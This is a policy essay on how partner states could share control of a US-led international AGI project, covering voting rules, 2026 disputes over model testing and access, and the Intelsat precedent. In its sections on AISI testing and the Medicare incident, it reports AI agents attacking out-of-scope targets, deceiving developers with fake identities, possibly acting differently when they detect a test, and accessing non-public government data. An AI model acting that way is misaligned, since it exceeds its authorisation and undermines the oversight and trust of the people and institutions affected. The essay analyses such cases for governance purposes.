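# Dividing authority in an international AGI project: which decisions partner states should share, and how to keep daily work fast

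## The problem: sharing control of a project that one state leads

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. Several researchers have proposed that a group of governments build it together, rather than leave it to private companies or one country. In most of these proposals, the United States would be the lead state, meaning that it would be far ahead of the other members, the partner states, in technology, money and computing power. Partner states would want a say in what the project does, while the lead state would want the project to be able to act without waiting for a committee. One proposed compromise gives partner states power over a short list of decisions and leaves the rest to the lead state.

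No group of governments had publicly started such a project by autumn 2026. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) knew of no direct precedent for states jointly developing frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) when they wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The evidence therefore has to come from written proposals and older joint projects in other technologies.

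Definitions of AGI differ, even within one research organisation. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, define it as one or more AI models that can match the best human performers in practically every kind of economically important mental work. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, including non-cognitive ones, more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A system could match the best lawyers and physicists and still fail this second test because it costs too much to run. The difference would matter in a treaty because Forethought's draft sets interim terms that members must replace within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. A ruling that AGI has arrived would therefore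 start the period for renegotiation, and the draft assigns that ruling, if one is needed, to an expert committee.

Forethought defines an international AGI project as a project to develop AGI, and from there superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), that the governments of multiple countries sponsor and "meaningfully" oversee. Most of the difficulty is in making the oversight meaningful. A state that pays its share and receives reports, but can't stop anything, provides little oversight.

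### From chips to release

A frontier model requires compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Someone has to pay for these and decide which country hosts them. In a training run, which often lasts months, the developer uses the chips to process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Further training fits the model's behaviour to a model specification, the document that sets out how it should behave and whom it should obey. Staff test the result for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. They may already be using the model in-house (internal deployment), for instance to write code for its successor. When the developer releases the model to outside users (external deployment), customers usually send requests to a model in the developer's data centres and receive answers without holding the weights.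 The developer decides who gets access, to which functions and at what price, and it can cut a customer off. It can also publish the weights, which is irreversible because anyone with a copy and enough compute can then run the model.

These steps repeat and overlap. Abecassis and colleagues point out that staying at the frontier usually takes multiple training runs, many experiments and quick changes after failed approaches in every generation of models. If partners had to approve each run, they would be voting constantly, and if they approved only the largest runs, they would miss much of the work leading up to them. Spending also comes in large, uneven amounts. In the same memo, Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that a leading cluster of chips will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. Both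 projections assume that past growth rates will continue, and Abecassis and colleagues urge caution about them.

Training costs the same however many people later use the model, so states can split the bill. The cost of use grows with the number of users in each country. A partner could pay its full share of the training and still depend on another state's data centres to benefit from the model. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that founding members could license the models, run them centrally and give members access, publish them, or combine these options, but they don't prescribe any of these.

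### What each side fears

For states that cannot train frontier models, Abecassis and colleagues see a choice between dependency and weakness. A dependent state buys American or Chinese systems, and its supplier could copy sensitive data, degrade or cut the service, hold back the best capabilities and build its own values into the model. Governments are more exposed than firms, which can change supplier, because citizens cannot opt out of the tax office or the public health service. A state that limits its use of foreign AI to avoid these dangers risks falling behind in productivity, science and defence. In a note, they add a worse outcome, in which a state is completely excluded, at any price, from economic sectors that run on frontier AI. This is the most speculative of the three outcomes because it assumes that automation has already removed labour as a meaningful input.

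Forethought worries more about abuse of power, because a single country in control of superintelligence could become a dictatorship at home or over the world. Its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) adds that if AI speeds up AI research enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Access to a good model at a fair price would then be a poor substitute for a vote. Forethought expects a coalition of democracies to be safer than one democracy alone, since each member fears the others and will demand checks. This argument does not show that the checks would bind a much stronger member.

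The lead state has its own reasons not to share control. Forethought expects an international project to be more bureaucratic than a purely American one, which could let competitors catch up or lead to incompetent decisions about a dangerous technology. More participants could also make secrets harder to keep, especially model weights. And the United States would give up the final say it could have alone over a technology with large commercial and military uses. Abecassis and colleagues, who write on behalf of the would-be partners, also worry about delay. They blame lengthy consensus processes for hampering some earlier multinational efforts and want appointed managers to have operational autonomy.

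Delay can sometimes help, though. One of Forethought's main hopes for the project is that it will have a lead large enough to pause for a few months at dangerous moments. A deadlocked board could stop work for just as long, but the project would not have chosen to stop, and a rival might be close enough to catch up.

Forethought's reasons for the lead state to share control include splitting costs, attracting foreign talent and securing a supply of chips. The need for chips gives some partners leverage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Forethought counts the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany among the essential countries in the semiconductor supply chain. These countries could in principle back demands by threatening to withhold equipment, although Forethought concedes that many such demands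 are far from likely today. Potential partners also depend on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized powers to build frontier AI without the United States or China, but they acknowledge that in practice this would require American chips.

### How uneven the starting point is

A November 2025 memo by Abecassis and colleagues puts the American share of global AI compute at about 75%, the Chinese share at 15% and the EU's at 5%. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose data the memo uses, dates the American and Chinese shares to May 2025. A chart in the memo with October 2025 data shows similar proportions, with compute equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 combined. The chart covers only a sample, since Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, about twelve times the chart's total.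 The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's cluster data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little.

A newer count, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* on 27 October 2026, uses customs records to track chips instead of looking for data centres. It found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The Chinese share is therefore uncertain, but no plausible correction removes the American lead. That lead may be growing. According to yearly Epoch figures relayed by Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter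 and so a weak source, the American share of new compute rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

A country's share of AI compute does not show who controls the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogues many systems that customers use remotely through the cloud, so a machine's location does not settle who benefits from it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and finds that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. The American government would have to contract for, buy or requisition this capacity before bringing it into a joint project. Until then, partner states voting on the project's board would have a say over very few chips.

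### Deciding slowly or losing the vote

With resources this unequal, the project needs a voting rule that allows efficient collective decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) describe the tension between these aims in terms of decision costs and exploitation costs. A stricter rule raises decision costs, because more states must agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because a majority can harm fewer states by outvoting them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) applies this trade-off to unanimity and majority voting. States join readily under unanimity but then struggle to pass anything, while majority voting is quick but makes states that expect to lose reluctant to join.

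Let *k* be the share of votes that a proposal needs, *D(k)* the burden of reaching a decision, and *E(k)* the expected harm to members who lose the vote. As *k* rises, *D* rises and *E* falls, and the best rule is the *k* that minimizes *D(k) + E(k)*. That *k* differs from one decision to the next. A project buys cooling equipment every month, and a bad purchase does little harm, so a low threshold is enough. It might publish model weights only once and could not undo it, so a high threshold justifies a slower vote. This is the theoretical case for a short list of reserved decisions, which need the agreement of some partners, and for leaving all other, ordinary decisions to the lead state or a manager.

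Decisions are hardest when both costs are high, such as whether to release a powerful model while a rival is a few weeks behind. No voting threshold keeps both costs low in such a case. Posner and Sykes consider every major existing voting system unsatisfactory in some way. They propose quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the price of *n* votes rises with *n* squared, so that a state can spend more on the questions it cares about most. They concede that this system may be too unusual for any organisation to adopt soon.

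In a hypothetical four-state project, the lead state, L, has 55% of the votes, and its partners P, Q and R have 20%, 15% and 10%. Giving members unequal shares of the votes is called weighted voting. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, here two-thirds. A headcount rule requires a given number of states to agree, whatever their shares. A blocking group is a set of members whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. A fallback rule determines what happens if members have not agreed by a deadline.

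| Rule | Support L needs | Partners that can block L |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes | None | None |
| Two-thirds of votes | P or Q | P and Q together |
| Two-thirds of votes, and three of the four states | Any two partners | Any two partners |
| Fallback after 30 days: 60% of votes, no headcount rule | Any one partner | Only all three together |

Under the two-thirds rule, R has a tenth of the votes but no influence. L and R together reach only 65%, and once P or Q joins L, R's votes are not needed. The headcount rule gives R as much influence as P. The fallback rule then removes most of that influence, because after 30 days L can choose whichever one partner asks for least. If L can wait a month, it has little reason to compromise sooner.

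L can block any proposal under all four rules, since the partners together have only 45% of the votes. The effect of blocking depends on whether members vote to allow a release or to stop one. If the project needs a vote to release a model, P and Q can together block the release under the two-thirds rule. But if the project may release a model unless members vote to stop it, L can let the release go ahead by refusing to stop it, even if P and Q both object.

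### Five questions for every case

A partner's percentage therefore says little about its power. Five questions get closer, for an AI proposal and for an older joint project alike.

1. **Which decisions are reserved?** A list that covers "deployment" may or may not include internal use, and a list that covers the budget may reach everything.
2. **Who decides them?** The deciders might be heads of government, a board of national representatives or a panel of experts. The votes they need, by share and by headcount, belong here too.
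3. **What happens without agreement?** The project may stop, carry on as before, move to a lower threshold or leave the choice to the lead state.
4. **What makes a partner's refusal hold?** A treaty clause is one answer. Others are a physical lock, or a supply that the project cannot replace. A right to leave is a further one: Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found exit clauses more common in organisations with majority or weighted voting than in those that decide unanimously, and they interpret the clauses as insurance for weak states. The insurance would cover less in an AGI project, where a departing partner may leave behind the weights that its money helped to produce.
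5. **What did the arrangement cost in time?** The relevant measure is the delay that partners' consent itself added, and a joint project can run late for many other reasons.

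## What allied governments could decide about frontier AI in 2026

A joint project would have to offer partner states more than they can get without one, and in 2026 they could not get much. Private American companies made nearly all the decisions from chips to release, including how large a model to train, when to release it and who could use it. The American government could overrule them, and did so in June. Allied governments could test some models before release, ask for explanations after an accident, request access, and set conditions for selling AI in their own territory. They depended on American consent for testing and access.

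Most of the evidence concerns two American developers. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its Mythos series is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the Astra series, which has raised similar worries about hacking.

### Testing by permission

Among the allies, the United Kingdom has the best access to unreleased models. Its government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to evaluate them. AISI's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Although AISI is well funded, its work has a weak legal basis. It sees models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

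Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. AISI first tested whether the model could break into systems and retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. In May a newer version finished it in six of ten, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so AISI could not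 say whether the model would get into a well-defended one.

AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside its instructions. The model completed an attack on out-of-scope software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The tests took place in a simulation with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of the simulation. AISI still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

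AISI ran these tests before Astra's release and published the results in late September, after the model had come out. The next round followed the same order. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's announcement on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run. OpenAI had put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale two weeks earlier, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The network again had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers get the model with stricter safeguards.

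AISI could not have stopped either release. It can warn a developer privately, and such warnings may have improved OpenAI's safeguards, though outsiders can't tell. But under a voluntary agreement, a release goes ahead unless the company decides otherwise. As a decision rule in the four-state example above, this would require members to act to stop a release, but the United Kingdom has no vote.

In September AISI lost some of its access too. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and, for the first time, left AISI out of its pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American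 agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior official said that the companies were American and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

The effect of a rule that the United States tests first depends on how soon the company releases the model afterwards. If the release follows the American review by a few days, AISI gets the model at about the same time as the public, and its findings come too late to affect the release.

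The policy lasted only a few weeks. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The announcement did not list them all, so it was unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was included. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report, describes lobbying by Narayan, but he credited a summit hosted by King Charles III. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

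AISI's skill probably helped it regain access, since few other bodies can do this work. But a minister had to negotiate for testing that AISI had been doing routinely, and Washington could change its mind again. In a joint project, a partner's right to test would need to survive policy changes in the lead state, and the timetable would have to leave time for tests before release.

### Notice: the Medicare incident

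A government can't object to something it doesn't know about. On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) accessed non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while the company was evaluating the model. OpenAI says the agent was searching for answers and saw no personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August, while reviewing training incidents after its agents hacked the American firm Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

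A parliamentary inquiry into AI took up the matter in Sydney on 6 October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had recently accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

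Kwon said ministers were not told directly because staff saw a technical problem and looked for technical contacts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, OpenAI says that it now monitors models in real time during training and that it reported a more recent breach to New South Wales within 48 hours. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia.

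The Australian government could hold a hearing, set up a task force and examine whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It was also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the weeks between the discovery in August and the email in September, because from June to August OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Finding out sooner would have required monitoring during the tests.

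The incident also suggests that the list of reserved decisions should cover more than external release. The agent was running inside OpenAI, on a model that no customer could use. A partner state with a full veto over releases would have had nothing to vote on before the breach, and for almost three months afterwards it would not have known there was a reason to meet. To deal with a case like this, partners would need a say in the safety rules for training and internal use, or at least a prompt report when those rules fail.

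### Who gets the model

Anthropic chose about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical infrastructure as the first recipients of Mythos Preview. When it proposed adding about 70 more, the White House objected. Officials were concerned about security, and some also feared that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve that many users without slowing the government's own use, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. The concern about compute would apply to any project that promises partners access, because the state that hosts the chips can serve itself first in a shortage.

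On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version for general use with its cyber abilities blocked, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and shut off both models for all its customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Hoefer explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that the company did this because it had no reliable way to screen users by nationality. Anthropic said the recall affected hundreds of millions of people.

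The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). Partners in a joint project would presumably send scientists and inspectors to work in it. If the models ran in American data centres and ordinary export law applied, a single letter could bar those people from the system they were there to build or check, even though the partners would keep their votes on the board.

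Access then came back for Americans first. In late June the US government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including the security firms Dragos and Cisco, had kept the older preview version throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. When Mythos 5.1 followed in September, it again went only to American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

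There is a case for leaving this kind of decision to the lead state. Officials believed users could get around the safeguards on Fable 5. Washington acted in an afternoon, while a board of several governments might have taken days, and that delay would have mattered if the danger was as great as officials thought. But it is hard to judge whether it was. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found it had exposed a few minor weaknesses that were already known. By another account, which Hoefer notes has only one source, officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The Commerce Department's letter is not public, so allied governments lost a service for a reason they could not examine.

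Hoefer focuses on the legal instrument, export controls, which lawmakers wrote for separate transfers such as the sale of a machine or the sending of a file. These controls are a poor fit for a model that answers requests from anywhere at any moment, and it is unclear whether the export is the weights, each answer or the capability itself. Hoefer argues that if the government settles such questions order by order, the orders will in effect become a rule that nobody has debated. A partner state would therefore want the founding treaty to specify how the lead state's export law applies to the project. It might let the lead state suspend access alone in an emergency but insist on a vote before the suspension becomes permanent.

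OpenAI instead sells Astra with safeguards against the riskier kinds of cyber assistance, and customers who want more of that assistance have to pass an additional security review. OpenAI sets these conditions of sale itself and can tighten or relax them without asking any government abroad. AISI did get Astra with the filters off, but its permission to test the model does not include permission to use it to defend British networks.

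### What the European Union can keep out

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules in the EU's 2024 AI Act for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can require a developer to hand over documents and information, and if these don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

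This comes closer to a reserved decision than anything the United Kingdom or Australia has. The Commission can act without the developer's consent, and refusing to cooperate costs the developer money. The Commission can keep a model out of Europe, but it can't lift an American export order or make an American company supply a model. When the June order cut off European users, the Commission could only protest. It called security a common problem and said that measures should not discriminate against partners, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika's summary of a Financial Times report.

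The Commission's power also weakens as models become more sensitive, because it depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe. If a model is reserved for American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was at its launch, the Commission has little to restrict. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, as well as systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A government AGI project could fall largely under these exemptions for years, even if it was training the world's most capable model. European members would then have to get their rights from the project's treaty.

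### Pledges, talks and a proposed compact

Several new arrangements in the autumn of 2026 dealt with the control of frontier AI, but none gave allied governments any decisions to make. The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and American technology companies. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed on that month includes only those two countries.

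Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included independent evaluators in the principles for legislation that he proposed in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Evaluators working inside the company might have noticed the Medicare breach sooner and reported it. But a company's pledge gives a foreign government no right to choose the evaluators, see all their findings or delay a release because of them.

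On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which the G20 group of large economies would adopt while the United Kingdom chairs it in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the public should benefit. Burnham also offered other countries AISI's expertise.

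If the G20 adopted all four aims, allied governments would be in a stronger position on testing and notice, where 2026 exposed clear gaps. The aims would not give states a vote on whether a company may train or release a particular model, or guarantee them access to one. The G20 would also need American agreement, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

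The companies have been more willing to sign general statements. On 4 December, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others joined King Charles in presenting ten principles for AI, one of which calls for prudence at the frontier. The principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). G20 leaders are due to consider the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

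## Intelsat, 1964 to 1973: fourteen decisions that needed allied votes

MacAskill and Hadshar offer Intelsat as a model for an AGI project because its founding agreement listed fourteen decisions that the United States could not take without votes from some of its partners. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in August 1964 to own and run a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States held 61% of the votes, and an American company managed the network.

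### A network the United States could have built alone

The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for talks with the Europeans in Rome in February 1964, said that only the United States had developed and launched communications satellites. It predicted that Europe would need several years to launch one with its own rockets, and many years to launch a competing network. The United States also had the money to proceed. The Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had created to set up the American-led network, raised $200 million by selling shares to the public, and it ordered the first satellite before the partners signed anything.

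MacAskill and Hadshar attribute the decision to share mainly to the Cold War. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in a field where the United States was ahead. A network that reached poor countries, and that other nations helped to own, was likely to earn more goodwill than a purely American one. Officials also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own system, which would probably have served only rich countries. The United States also needed some foreign consent, because the network required ground stations abroad and radio frequencies that countries allocated by vote, with one vote per country.

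European governments briefly considered threatening to build a rival network, but their technology was not good enough, so they bargained as a bloc instead. COMSAT wanted to talk to each country separately, but on 14 March 1964 the Europeans replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". Washington accepted this but insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight, and these three countries turned out to matter a great deal in the voting.

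The State Department thought American bargaining power might peak in the first years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. It also expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage the temporary one. The two sides agreed on roughly those terms in 1964. The interim agreement favoured the United States and committed the members to negotiate a permanent replacement.

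The Europeans also influenced the project before they had any votes. In the spring of 1964 the US Defense Department wanted to share COMSAT's satellites. European officials called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. The military eventually set up separate systems. European objections were not the only reason, since a senior congressman and some of the president's advisers also opposed sharing. But the Europeans could still threaten to stay out, which a country can no longer do once it has signed.

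### Owners, a committee, a manager and contractors

Each government either invested in Intelsat directly or named a telecommunications body to invest. The British investor was the Postmaster General, and the American one was COMSAT. Each investor paid a percentage of the costs, called its quota, which determined its share of the satellites and its votes on the governing body, the Interim Communications Satellite Committee. A seat required a quota of at least 1.5%, so small investors such as Denmark and Norway, with 0.4% each, had to share a representative with others.

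COMSAT was also the manager. It drafted the annual programme and budget, recommended which type of satellite to build, chose outside firms to do the building, and operated the finished system. It could place contracts of up to $125,000 largely on its own. Above that, it had to invite bids on the Committee's conditions and keep the Committee informed, and above $500,000 it needed the Committee's approval. If bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time, COMSAT and the Committee were to spread the work among members roughly in line with their quotas. A country could not claim contracts for an expensive or late product just because it had paid its share.

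COMSAT therefore proposed plans as manager and then cast 61% of the votes on them as the American member. It also had to satisfy its shareholders. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of its stock and the general public owned the other half. The US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. *International Satellite Communications and the Law* describes COMSAT as the dominant participant in the 1964 negotiations, so it helped write the terms of its own role as manager.

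The partners had some protection. COMSAT had to follow the Committee's policies and give any representative the information they needed to do their job, and it could not set its own management fee. But the Committee could not vote to replace COMSAT, because the agreement named it as manager.

### How 12.5 points brought in the Europeans

Negotiators based the quotas mainly on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic in 1968. The United States conceded in *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT*, its 1967 proposal for a permanent organisation, that these forecasts were preliminary and incomplete, partly because they left out most uses other than voice calls. The forecasts also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Soviet officials, whom the Americans briefed in Geneva in June 1964, objected to a US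 majority that rested on telephone traffic and took little account of television.

*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), the British government's printed text of the treaty, lists the opening quotas. The United States had 61.0%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75%, Italy 2.2%, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0% each. Ten smaller European investors shared the remaining 5.7%.

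MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share of the votes as 60.1%, which can't be right. They also report that the share could never fall below 50.5%, but new members could take up to 17% of the votes, shrinking the founders' quotas in proportion. That would reduce a 60.1% share to 49.9% and a 61% share to 50.6%. The difference matters because the Committee took ordinary decisions by a majority of votes cast whenever it failed to reach unanimity. With 50.6%, the United States could always win such a vote alone, although a quorum required other members with at least 8.5% of the votes to attend.

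The fourteen reserved decisions had a stricter rule. A proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share of the votes. The United States held 61%, so a proposal needed 73.5%, and the United States had to find 12.5 points among its partners. The partners held only 39% between them, so they could not pass anything against American opposition. The United States would have kept this veto with any share above 43.75%, because the other members' combined votes would still have fallen short of the threshold.

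For some of the fourteen decisions, the requirement fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the Committee had not agreed within 60 days of a proposal. This was the fallback rule. The opening quotas show what the difference meant:

| Partners voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
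| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and France | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |

Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points. Even with their support, the United States at first needed another 4 points, which had to come from Europe. France could supply them alone, and so could Italy and Switzerland together. The Europeans held 30.5 points and needed more than 26.5 to block a proposal, so they had to stay almost united. After 60 days, blocking took more than 30.5 points, so the Europeans could no longer do it on their own. The United States then needed only 8.5 points from its partners, and the United Kingdom, the largest of them, held 0.1 points less than that.

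European influence also shrank as Intelsat grew, because the thresholds of 12.5 and 8.5 points stayed the same. Once new members from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, they and Canada, Australia and Japan, which would then have 8.1%, could together give the United States 12.5 points without any European votes. If new members had reached their 17% limit, non-European partners could have had 24.1%. They would not always have sided with Washington, but the United States had more potential supporters. A project that expects to admit members later should therefore test its voting rule on the future membership as well as the founders.

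### The list

The fourteen decisions largely determined the network's cost and design. Each needed 12.5 points of partner support, and four had a fallback.

| Reserved decision | Fallback to 8.5 points after 60 days? |
|---|---|
| 1. Type of satellites and control equipment | Yes, for the first global network |
| 2. General technical standards for ground stations | No |
| 3. Budgets, by major category | Yes, for the first two phases |
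| 4. Adjustments to the accounts of past spending | No |
| 5. Price per unit of satellite use | No |
| 6. Contributions beyond the original $200 million estimate | No |
| 7. Contracts above $500,000 | Yes, for the first two phases |
| 8. Launch programme, choice of launch supplier and launch contracts | Yes, for the first two phases |
| 9. Quotas of states that joined in the first six months without a place on the original list | No |
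| 10. Financial terms for states that joined later | No |
| 11. Withdrawals, including what a departing state owed | No |
| 12. Recommending amendments to the Special Agreement, the investors' contract | No |
| 13. Rules of procedure for the Committee and its advisory bodies | No |
| 14. COMSAT's fee as manager | No |

The fallback applied only to the first two phases, an experimental satellite due in 1965 and a basic global network due in late 1967. For later improvements, the 12.5-point requirement had no time limit. The United States could therefore get past European objections while it was in a hurry, and the Europeans had more control over later generations of satellites, provided that new members did not dilute their votes first.

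COMSAT's existing contracts were exempt from approval. The Committee had to treat them as continuing obligations and could only review the spending afterwards. One of these contracts was for the first satellite, so the partners helped pay for it but had no say in who built it. An AGI project that took over a company's data centres and unfinished models would raise the same problem. Before joining, partners would need to agree on which earlier commitments they were accepting.

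Decisions about individual access to the satellites were not on the list. Setting general standards for ground stations needed allied votes, but approving a particular station or allotting satellite capacity did not. The United States on its own could in principle have refused to approve a station. The agreement reduced that risk by providing for access without discrimination and directing the Committee to meet members' requests as far as feasible.

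Partners also had financial protections. No investor had to pay more than its share of the original $200 million estimate. If an investor declined to contribute more, others could cover its part, and its quota and votes would fall accordingly. If total contributions were going to exceed $300 million, all the investors had to meet in a special conference before the Committee could decide. A state could leave with three months' notice, but it still owed its unpaid contributions and a sum towards the future costs of contracts Intelsat had already signed.

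### Fast progress, unanimous votes and unhappy partners

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, less than eight months after the agreement. Intelsat's coverage reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. That was quick for a new technology, although the agreement had aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967. It is unclear whether voting caused any of the delay. The fallback limited how long the Europeans could hold up an early budget, contract or launch on their own, but several disputes in a row could still have delayed the work by months.

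MacAskill and Hadshar report that members took most decisions unanimously. This shows that the Committee could work, but it is weaker evidence of how much influence the partners had. On an ordinary decision, a partner had little reason to force a vote it was certain to lose, so unanimity would not be a sign of influence. Unanimity on a reserved decision would be such a sign if COMSAT had changed its plan beforehand to avoid a defeat, which it had reason to do.

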